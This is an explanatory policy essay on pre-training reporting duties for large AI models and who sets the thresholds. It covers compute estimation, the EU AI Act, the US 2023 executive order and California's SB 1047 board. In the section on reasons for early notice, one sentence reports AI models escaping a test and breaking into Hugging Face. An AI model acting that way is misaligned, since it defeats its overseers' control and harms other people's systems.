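# Should a government-appointed committee decide which AI models must be reported before training?

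## What is reported before training, and what a committee would decide

A pre-training report is a notice in which a company tells a government that it is about to train a large AI model, or has just started. A US presidential order of October 2023 called for such notices, and the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires them today. Most AI models are too small to interest a government, so each rule needs a way to identify the ones that must be reported. A legislature can specify these models in the law or delegate the choice to an agency, an official or a committee of appointed experts. How well a committee would choose depends on what a developer knows about a model before training it.

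### Training compute

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During a training run, a computer feeds data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model learns from it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. The total does not depend on how fast the computer runs. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 US order, would need more than half a million of those chips running at full speed for a week.

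Developers can work out the total before they begin, because it follows from two choices they have to make anyway: how big the model will be and how much data it will see. For most large language models the rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre that shares a main title and an author with Heim and Koessler's paper, explain where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Passing the error backward, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about four.

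Suppose a developer has 20 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10^13. For a model with one trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

For a model with 100 billion active parameters:

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The word "active" matters because many large models send each token through only part of the network, and the idle parameters add no computation. The trillion-parameter model exceeds a threshold of 10^26, while the smaller one exceeds only the EU's threshold of 10^25. The smaller model's developer would have to notify the EU but would not have had to report it under the general threshold in the US order.

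A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. With 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second and reaching 40% of that, the trillion-parameter run would take about five weeks. Assembling that many chips takes planning, which is the practical reason a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts.

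The simple formula gives a close but not exact estimate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. With that tolerance, an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 covers a range from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25, so a developer close to a threshold can in good faith arrive at an estimate on either side of it.

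Whoever sets a threshold must also decide which computing counts toward it, and that leaves even more room for judgment. Engineers call the first and largest stage of training "pre-training" (in "pre-training report" the word just means before training). Smaller stages then sharpen particular skills. Heim and Koessler would count only the large stage, since the later ones were usually around 1% of it when they wrote. The European Commission also counts the later stages and the computing a developer uses to generate its own private training data, including samples it throws away. This difference is becoming more important. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computing for its R1 model on the later stages.

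Governments care about what a model can do, but nobody can generally measure that until after training. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how statutes and agencies might define the term, gives this as the basic reason for using compute. Before training, regulators have only the developer's own forecast and inputs such as compute, data and money. Compute tracks capability loosely and danger even more loosely. Heim and Koessler accept this and recommend compute only as a first filter, to find the models that deserve a closer look.

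### A report, a licence and a review

A developer that files a pre-training report can carry on training, whereas one that needs a licence has to wait for permission. A pre-release review happens after training. Outside evaluators test the finished model before the public gets it, and whether they can hold it back depends on the law. A notice can also come after training. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register, with no licensing or mandatory standards, in which developers would enter a model before they deploy it.

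A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold must not only report it but also assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The notice is still not a licence, but wrongly including a model has greater consequences than it would under a rule that required only reporting, because the developer must run a compliance programme as well as file a form.

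The form itself can be short. The Commission asks for the compute estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the developer reached it. Erben and colleagues would add the number and type of chips, the share of peak speed the developer expects, and a timeline with a minimum and maximum duration, so that officials can check the sum. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, has a much longer list, which includes:

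- the start and end dates, and the location and ownership of the computing cluster;
- the training data, for instance how much of it is biological sequence data;
- the capabilities the developer expects, and whether they come near any of its own risk limits;
- the security around the run, and who will test the model, with how many weeks to do it.

Belfield points out that officials can check several of these items against one another. Duration, compute, data and expected capability should be consistent, and if they are not, an official has reason to ask why.

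### The reasons for asking early, and the costs

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. According to 高, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A reporting duty that begins at release does not cover a model that a company trains but never releases.

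Governments also need time. Evaluators can plan their work if they know when training will end, and agencies that deal with cyberattacks or crime can prepare for what a new model might make easier. Time matters more when the staff is small. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A training run typically lasts two to six months, so a notice at the start gives about that much warning. Belfield adds that advance notice helps keep companies honest, because others can later hold a company to what it said about the results it expected and who would test the model.

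However, a report filed before training provides little information about a model's danger, because the model has no behaviour yet to examine. It is best treated as advance warning that a model is coming. Erben and colleagues, who favour early notice, concede that the information may have limited value for assessing risk. They recommend a fuller report once training is complete and another when the model is final.

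Companies worry most about losing secrecy, because the dates and compute of their training runs reveal their costs and hint at their release schedules. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, therefore propose sending details of upcoming runs only to government bodies, while other developers and outside experts would see information about risks and safeguards. This would keep the details from competitors, but they could still leak, and a government file listing where each large run takes place and how the company guards it would be a target for theft. Belfield replies that the largest clusters are getting too big to hide anyway. That may be true of their locations, but companies can still hide their security arrangements.

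For the largest developers, paperwork looks like the weakest objection. They already have nearly everything on Belfield's list, and writing it down costs a small fraction of what the training run costs. The objection gets stronger when smaller firms also have to report, either because the threshold is lowered or because computing gets cheaper while the threshold stays the same.

Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's plans become more definite as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has an approximate parameter count and an idea of the computing available. It works out the design one to three months ahead, and small trial runs in the last weeks make its estimates reliable. They would have the developer give notice when it commits its machines, which they say happens between a few days and four weeks before the start. An earlier notice gives officials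 longer to prepare but may describe a model that never gets built. The EU allows two weeks from when the developer knows it will cross the threshold, so a notice can arrive after training has begun. Some developers may also stop training in distinct runs and update one model continuously, which would leave no obvious start date for setting a deadline.

### Setting the threshold and designating a model

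A committee could set the general reporting threshold, which binds every developer and lets each one know in advance whether it must report. Or it could designate a specific model or company, which would then have to report regardless of the threshold.

Setting a threshold resembles making law, because the committee has to judge how many models officials can handle, how much burden is tolerable and which risks matter, and it has no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, arguing that the lower figure catches too many older models. A committee that agreed would free the 100-billion-parameter model in the example above from the presumption that triggers the EU's duties, without having examined that model.

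Designation can catch a small but dangerous model that any compute threshold would miss. It is also closer to judging a case, because it singles out one company, which will expect reasons and a chance to respond. In the EU, a developer whose model the Commission has designated based on its capabilities or impact can request a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

A committee can designate a model before training only if someone tells it about the planned run, a difficulty that does not arise when it sets a threshold. The notice could come from the developer, under a lower threshold that triggers a very short report, or from a cloud company that rents out the chips. The committee could also designate companies instead of models and require each of them to report every large run. But a general rule, rather than the designation of single models, has to determine most of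 what governments hear about before training, and the committee's power over that rule matters most.

A committee could control all of the reporting rule or only part of it. The 2023 US order told the Department of Commerce to define the "set of technical conditions" for reporting, so the department could choose both the measure and the threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but kept a cost floor of $100 million in the statute, which only the legislature could change. A committee that could change only the threshold could not switch to another measure if compute stopped being the right one.

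### Where the decision can lie

The legislature can keep the power to set the reporting threshold. A threshold in a statute has the most democratic authority and is the hardest to overturn in court. It is also the hardest to change, which is a serious drawback because the compute used in leading training runs has been growing four- to five-fold a year.

A legislature can give the decision to one official, such as a cabinet secretary. Everyone then knows who made the decision, and the official's agency can build expertise that the legislature lacks. But a single official can also reverse course after an election or under private pressure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that very broad delegations of this kind let unelected officials choose which models to regulate, and that US courts have become more willing to strike down such choices where the statute does not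 clearly authorise them.

A committee is binding if its vote settles the matter or if a rule cannot take effect without its approval. Because several members have to agree, a company or a president will find it harder to get a result by pressuring one of them. The need for agreement also means that the committee can deadlock and that each member bears only a small share of the responsibility for a bad decision.

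An advisory committee supplies expertise and leaves the decision to an official. In the EU's version, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model, and the Commission decides whether to designate it. This keeps a single decision-maker accountable, but the official may ignore the advice, so the committee's influence depends on whether ignoring it has consequences.

Alternatively, developers can classify themselves. Any compute threshold involves some self-classification, because the developer calculates the compute. Officials can check the result by asking for two compute estimates, one based on the model's parameters and one based on the hardware. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong. That is a loose check, since the EU and American thresholds themselves differ by a factor of ten.

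Most real schemes mix these approaches. SB 1047 put a figure in the statute and let an agency replace it, but if the agency did nothing, the original figure stayed in force. A default like this makes a slow or deadlocked committee much less dangerous. Erben and colleagues prefer a permanent regulatory body to committees that meet from time to time, because people build expertise by following the subject continuously. Their argument leaves open who should have the final vote.

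The same questions apply to each arrangement, in AI and in the other fields that use review bodies:

- Who appoints the deciders, and who can remove them? Regulatory capture, the bending of decisions towards the interests of the regulated companies, can start with appointments, and so can political control.
- Who can overrule them? It may be a minister, the legislature or a court, and sometimes it is nobody until the next election.
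- Are the criteria public? A developer that cannot see the test cannot tell before a run whether it has to report, and outsiders cannot tell whether the deciders applied the test evenly.
- What expertise do they have? Kolt and colleagues ask that government recipients of reports be able to understand them, keep them secure, act on them and do so impartially. Few bodies have all of that now.
- How fast can they act? An ordinary US rule takes from several months to several years to make. A designation that takes longer than a few weeks will often arrive after the training it was meant to precede.

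## The US reporting rule of 2023 to 2025, where one cabinet secretary decided

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which let the Secretary of Commerce decide which training runs American companies had to report. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. The Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had 90 days to start collecting reports.

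### The duty and the interim thresholds

The reporting duty is in section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's daily journal of rules and orders. It applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". A dual-use foundation model was a widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Companies had to report:

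- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

A developer cannot apply most of that definition before training, so the order required the Secretary to define, and "thereafter update as needed on a regular basis", the technical conditions for reporting. Until she did, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data.

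The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could reach it in about a month, and a well-funded university laboratory might have that many chips.

The interim wording also had a small flaw. It covered any model that "was trained" above the threshold, which literally means a finished model, although the duty to report extended to planned training.

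Raimondo had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence before setting new conditions, but she did not need their agreement. The order gave her no criteria for choosing a new threshold, so developers had no way to predict what it would be.

### A survey first, then a proposed rule

The work fell to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that the bureau's existing regulations for surveying the defence industry required no reports until it sent out a survey. The bureau sent one on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Raimondo had announced the plan at a Stanford event, according to Akin Gump's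 *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

A survey reaches only the companies that officials already know about. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a standing duty instead, under which developers would have to come forward themselves. It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the country. Universities and research centres counted too. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) sets out the procedure:

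1. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a developer would email the bureau if it was conducting a training run above the threshold or planned one within the next six months. The same went for acquiring a very large computing cluster.
2. The bureau would reply with questions on the topics in the order, and could add others. The developer would have 30 days to answer.
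3. If an answer was incomplete, the developer would have 14 days to correct it. Requests for clarification would allow seven days, with extensions on request.
4. A developer that had reported once and had nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it could stop.

The amount of warning would have depended on when the developer planned the run relative to the reporting dates. Suppose a developer intends to start a run on 1 September. If it has already planned the run in April, the bureau learns of it on 15 April, four and a half months ahead. If it decides on the run in May, the bureau learns of it on 15 July, just under seven weeks ahead. If it first plans the run in late July, it does not have to report it until 15 October, when the run might be half finished. Most large runs take longer than that to plan, so the six-month look-ahead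 would probably have required developers to report them before they started, but a company in a hurry could have started first and reported afterwards without breaking the rule.

The first email would also have needed only to identify the activity. The details would have followed after the bureau sent its questions, and the proposal set no deadline for sending them. The bureau could not have delayed a training run at any stage.

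Members of the public had 30 days to comment. The bureau asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, about how to collect and store such sensitive information, and about the thresholds. On the thresholds it put forward specific figures:

| | Interim conditions, October 2023 | Proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
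| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations | same figure, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second | more than 10^20 operations per second, with a network faster than 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |

So the bureau proposed to change the definition of a cluster and keep the model threshold. Dropping the single-site condition would have brought in clusters spread over several buildings, while requiring a faster network would have excluded some others. The cluster reports would have been a useful check on the model reports, because they would have shown roughly who could train a reportable model within a month. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak, completes 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

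The bureau did not specifically ask whether compute was still the right measure, and its only explanation for the 10^26 figure was that the order had used it.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It expected the number of companies to grow but added that the Secretary's future updates might limit the increase. So it already saw the threshold as a way to control how many companies had to report. The Secretary would have chosen whether to let more companies in or raise the threshold to keep them out.

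In a comment on the rule for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) asked for fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns against government use of emergency powers, wanted the bureau to withdraw the rule. It objected mainly to the law behind the rule, but also to the red tape and the risk to trade secrets.

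### A power for surveying the defence industry

That law was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry towards military needs. Its strongest powers let the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials. Biden's order used a milder power, Section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, and specifically to study how well American industry can support national defence. Presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to the bureau.

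The bureau argued that AI models had become part of the defence industry. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and radar already used them, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable ones, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The bureau also asked for test results on biological weapons and cyberattacks because it wanted to prepare for hostile states or terrorists using the models.

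Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, objects that the power to demand information exists to serve the Act, so it can extend no further than the Act's purposes. Mehra reads those purposes as securing goods that national defence needs, and notes that past presidents mostly used the Act for tangible things such as minerals, vaccines and ventilators. Mehra argues that AI was not in short supply, and that the government seemed to want the information mainly to prepare future regulation, which is a job for Congress. A court might also, Mehra adds, apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant it.

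Other critics argued more bluntly that the Act was about production, not restriction, or that AI was no emergency. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written before the proposed rule, calls these arguments "legally dubious". The wording of the Act supports that judgment. Its stated policy covers defence needs in peacetime as well as in emergencies, and a company that has to report a training run can still carry it out.

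Mehra's argument is harder to dismiss. LawAI concedes that the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier surveys each covered an industry at one moment, whereas Biden demanded reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush complained that even peacetime surveys under section 705 would intrude on private business. The bureau did not help its case when it announced the proposed rule and described the information as vital for making sure that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like product regulation than a study of industrial capacity.

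But the Act does mention industry studies, and Mehra's brief quotes that clause without addressing it separately. Mehra also thinks that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Both sides therefore accept that the government may ask AI developers some questions under this law. They disagree about how closely the questions must relate to defence and how long the government can keep asking them. The legal basis for the one-off survey of January 2024 was fairly strong, but it was weaker for the permanent quarterly report. No court appears to have ruled on either. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued in January 2024, but only to obtain records of why the administration had invoked the Act, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI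 Overreach* (2024).

Relying on an old statute had another drawback, which appeared after Biden left office. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that Hegseth was probably invoking the Act's power to compel production, which is far more coercive than the reporting power that Republicans had called overreach. Rozenshtein argues that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act does not apply to AI at all.

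Most of the Act's powers were also temporary, due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which describes a House bill to extend them by five years. The administration was still looking to use the Act in October, when CBS News reported a plan to raise fuel production with its funding. Any reporting duty based on the Act will last only if Congress keeps renewing the Act's powers.

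### What companies reported

Some companies did report, but only by answering the January survey. In its September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the bureau wrote that it had collected information through that survey, and it referred to "companies that completed the survey". The quarterly reports never began, because they depended on the proposed rule.

Almost nothing else about the reports is public. When the order came out, Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to disclose their future large models, but the bureau did not name any respondents in its proposal or say how many there were. LawAI could find only social media posts by the department announcing that it had begun requiring reports. The Defense Production Act forbids the government from publishing such information unless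 the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether any company reported a run above 10^26 before starting it, or whether officials acted on what they learned. The bureau believed in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the companies' answers may have been mostly about plans. This secrecy protects companies, and there is a good argument for keeping security arrangements secret. But it also prevented anyone outside the government from judging whether the Secretary had set the threshold at the right level. Publishing a yearly count of the reports would have helped outsiders judge this while revealing very little to competitors.

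### Revocation

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order he used also rescinded other Biden actions. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American AI. A further order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), built on it and gave the aim as US "dominance across many domains".

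The bureau seems to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the proposed rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalised. The comment period closed only 14 weeks before Trump took office. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, since an agency normally must hold another round of notice and comment to repeal one, although a new administration could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime.

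Giving the decision to one official made the scheme fast when Raimondo used powers she already had. The survey went out 88 days after Biden signed the order. She could also have changed the threshold without a vote, after consulting four colleagues, but the threshold for models never changed. Once the bureau chose to write a formal rule, it took more than ten months just to publish a proposal.

The rule was easy to abolish more because it rested on an executive order than because Raimondo, a single cabinet secretary, made the decision. If Biden had given the decision to a committee in the same order, Trump could have abolished the committee by revoking the order. A reporting duty in a statute would have survived the change of president, though a new Secretary with the same discretion could still have raised the threshold until no company had to report. A committee whose members serve fixed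 terms under a statute might have resisted such a change. In 2026, Trump asked for a voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409.

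## California's proposed Board of Frontier Models, and the laws that replaced it

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have given an appointed Board of Frontier Models the power to block changes to the state's compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, so the board never met. Lawmakers changed the board's design considerably before passing the bill, and committee papers and letters from those months show what they wanted from such a board and what companies feared.

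### A division in the Department of Technology

As the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it in April, the first version of Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology, but no board. The bill would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks.

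Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it could, it certified this to the Division under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to put safeguards in place, give the Division a written safety protocol, and hold off training if an unreasonable risk remained. This pre-training report was more ambitious than the federal one because the developer had to judge the model's danger as well as provide facts about its own precautions.

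The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, objected that a developer has to train a model before it can test it. This basic point was sound, but the Chamber exaggerated in concluding that nobody could train a frontier model under the bill, since a developer without the certificate could still proceed under the safeguards. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the advance certificate, so every developer of a covered model would have to do the same preparatory work, whatever capabilities it expected the model to have.

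The same committee gave the Division the power to change the compute threshold starting in 2027, because the figure could prove too high or too low. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless and the Division would be overwhelmed with paperwork about them.

The threshold for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, looked worse still. Under the bill, whoever fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the general threshold. But OpenAI had said its models start to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Below the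 fine-tuning threshold, the original developer would have stayed responsible for changes it had not made and could hardly foresee.

The new power raised a concern because the Division would now both choose which developers the law covered and influence how strictly it applied to them, through its guidance and its accreditation of auditors. As a check on the Division, the committee put a five-member Board of Frontier Models above it and moved both into the Government Operations Agency, the parent body of the Department of Technology. The governor would appoint one member each from academia, industry and the open-source community (people who publish models for anyone to use and modify), and each house of the Legislature would appoint one more. The committee hoped that a mix of perspectives would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias". The bill reserved no seat for an expert in weapons,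 cyberattacks or AI safety.

### How the Division disappeared and the Board grew

The objections that changed the bill that summer were mostly about the Division. In a July letter to the Assembly, Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, called the Division's mandate "broad yet vague" and said its staff would lack first-hand experience of building frontier models. Hank Dempsey, who signed the letter, warned that the Division might act on its own opinions or political agenda and harm start-ups as well as large developers. Maginative's *California’s AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* (2024) reports that many other critics also doubted the Division's expertise.

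Some opponents went much further. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* quotes a claim that the Division would have "police powers" to jail developers. The Division could only have advised the Attorney General, who would have had to go to court. The bill's perjury clause did give the claim a little substance.

Anthropic wanted to abolish the Division and leave the Government Operations Agency with a narrower power to raise the threshold, after public notice and comment, but never lower it. This would keep officials from gradually extending the law to smaller developers. But if they found a smaller model to be dangerous, they would have to wait for the Legislature to act.

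Wiener accepted part of this in amendments of 15 August. They removed the Division and gave its three most important jobs to the Government Operations Agency: raising or lowering the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. The Board stayed to oversee the agency and grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, describes the Division's removal as a response to concerns about excessive institutional overhead. The amendments also dropped the penalty of perjury and no longer required developers to specify their tests before training, because testing methods often change during a long run.

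From the New World, a blog hostile to the bill, was wrong to accuse Wiener of simply renaming the Division as the Board. The Board had been in the bill since June, and the staff work went to an existing agency. But the blog correctly implied that the power to change the threshold had survived.

### The nine members

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text, divided the seats like this:

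| Who appoints | Seats | Required background |
|---|---|---|
| Governor, with Senate confirmation | 5 | One member of the open-source community, one of the AI industry, and one expert each in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in AI safety, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
| Speaker of the Assembly | 2 | Academics with expertise in AI |
| Senate Rules Committee | 2 | None |

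The governor would have chosen five members, a majority, though the Senate could have rejected any of them. Members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in an entity the Board regulated. The financial restriction would have made the industry seat hard to fill. An engineer with a salary and shares from OpenAI or Google would presumably not qualify, so the member would have to come from a smaller company or have cut all financial ties with the leading ones. The restriction was a sensible protection against regulatory capture, but the Board would have had less current knowledge of how companies plan large training runs.

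The members would have been less independent than these rules suggest. Each would have served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. A governor who expected to lose a vote could have dismissed up to five members beforehand. The Senate would have had to confirm their replacements but would have had no say in the dismissals. Fixed terms would have prevented this. The bill also set no quorum for the Board, no deadline for its votes and no duty to give reasons.

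### What the Board could change

The agency would write the regulations, and the Board would approve or refuse them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the agency had to update the two compute thresholds, for new models and for fine-tuning. It had to take into account:

- how much compute had gone into covered models that looked reasonably likely to cause critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal rules;
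- comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from certain weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight; or comparably grave harm. The June version required the updated definition to apply to the models posing the "greatest risk" of such harm. The final text changed this to "significant risk", which gave the agency more freedom to include models other than the riskiest.

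The agency would also have needed the Board's approval for its audit rules and safety guidance. The Board would therefore have controlled both the reach and the strictness of the law, which were the two things that had worried the Assembly committee. If the Board had blocked the first update, the original threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force.

The $100 million cost floor, which only the Legislature could change, restricted the Board more than it might seem to. A new model had to exceed it as well as the compute threshold, at average cloud prices, and the sum would rise only with inflation. (Fine-tuning had a floor of its own, at $10 million.) Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is 40% of its peak. In an hour it performs

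4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations

and $100 million pays for 50 million such hours:

5 × 10^7 × (1.44 × 10^18) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

At that price, if the Board had approved a cut in the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the change would have added only models trained with between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because smaller ones would have cost less than $100 million. If the price had fallen to $1 an hour, $100 million would have bought 1.44 × 10^26 operations. The cost floor would then have exempted even some models above the original threshold, so lowering the threshold would have had no effect.

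So the Board could have exempted models from the law by approving a higher threshold, but it had little power to bring more models under the law, and that power would have shrunk as computing got cheaper. In practice, this came close to the one-way power Anthropic had asked for. The Assembly committee had seen the problem in June and accepted that the Legislature might one day have to lower the floor.

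### What came before training and what came after

SB 1047 required preparation before training but very little reporting. In order, its main duties were:

| When | What the developer had to do | What the state would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, adopt a safety and security protocol and put senior staff in charge of it | A redacted copy of the protocol, which the developer also had to publish; the full text if the Attorney General asked |
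| Before release, or any use beyond training and testing | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests, add safeguards and make the model's actions traceable | Nothing automatically |
| Within 30 days after first release or use, then yearly | Have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance | The statement |
| Yearly from 2026 | Hire an independent auditor | A redacted audit report, also public |
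| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it | The report |

The protocol was the only document due before training. It had to describe how the developer would test the model and when the developer would shut it down, but not the date, place or size of the planned run. Officials could have guessed from a company's first protocol that a large run was near, but they might have heard nothing new about later runs if the company kept the same protocol. Cloud companies would have known more, because they had to assess whether a customer using enough computing to train a covered model intended to train one. They had to keep records for seven years, but the Attorney General would have seen those records only on request.

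A developer that skipped the preparation faced a financial penalty only if this resulted in harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation was at most 10% of the cost of the model's training compute. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to comply.

The August amendments separated the task of setting the threshold from that of receiving developers' protocols and certificates. In the June version, the Division did both. In the final version, the agency and the Board set the threshold, while the Attorney General received the documents. The agency and the Board could have read the published copies, but the bill gave them no right to the full ones. As a side effect, they would have had to judge each year which models posed a significant risk without the most detailed evidence the state could obtain.

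### The last objections and the veto

In a second letter in August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was still uneasy that the Government Operations Agency would take over some of the Division's powers. The agency's guidance would not bind developers, but its rules would bind the auditors who had to examine them. Amodei thought the agency might produce well-defined standards, but that if it handled the role badly, audits might miss the main safety issues.

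Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Democratic members of Congress from California, remained opposed. Supporters often argued that only a few major firms would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) replied that these firms might then influence the regulators to protect their own position. This is a serious objection to a board that votes on the threshold every year. The large developers would follow each vote closely and could afford to lobby, while few other people would notice if the threshold changed. The ban on financial interests would have kept the companies' shareholders off the Board, but the companies could still have supplied most of the technical arguments the Board heard.

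Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the Board once, without criticising it. He objected to judging models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology.

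The Board was the bill's main way to stay up to date, but it would have done little to address these complaints. It could not have replaced compute with a measure of actual risk, and the cost floor would have excluded small, specialised models. But the law Newsom signed a year later also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and does no more about small models. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether a committee should set the scope of an AI law.

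### SB 53, where a department recommends and the Legislature decides

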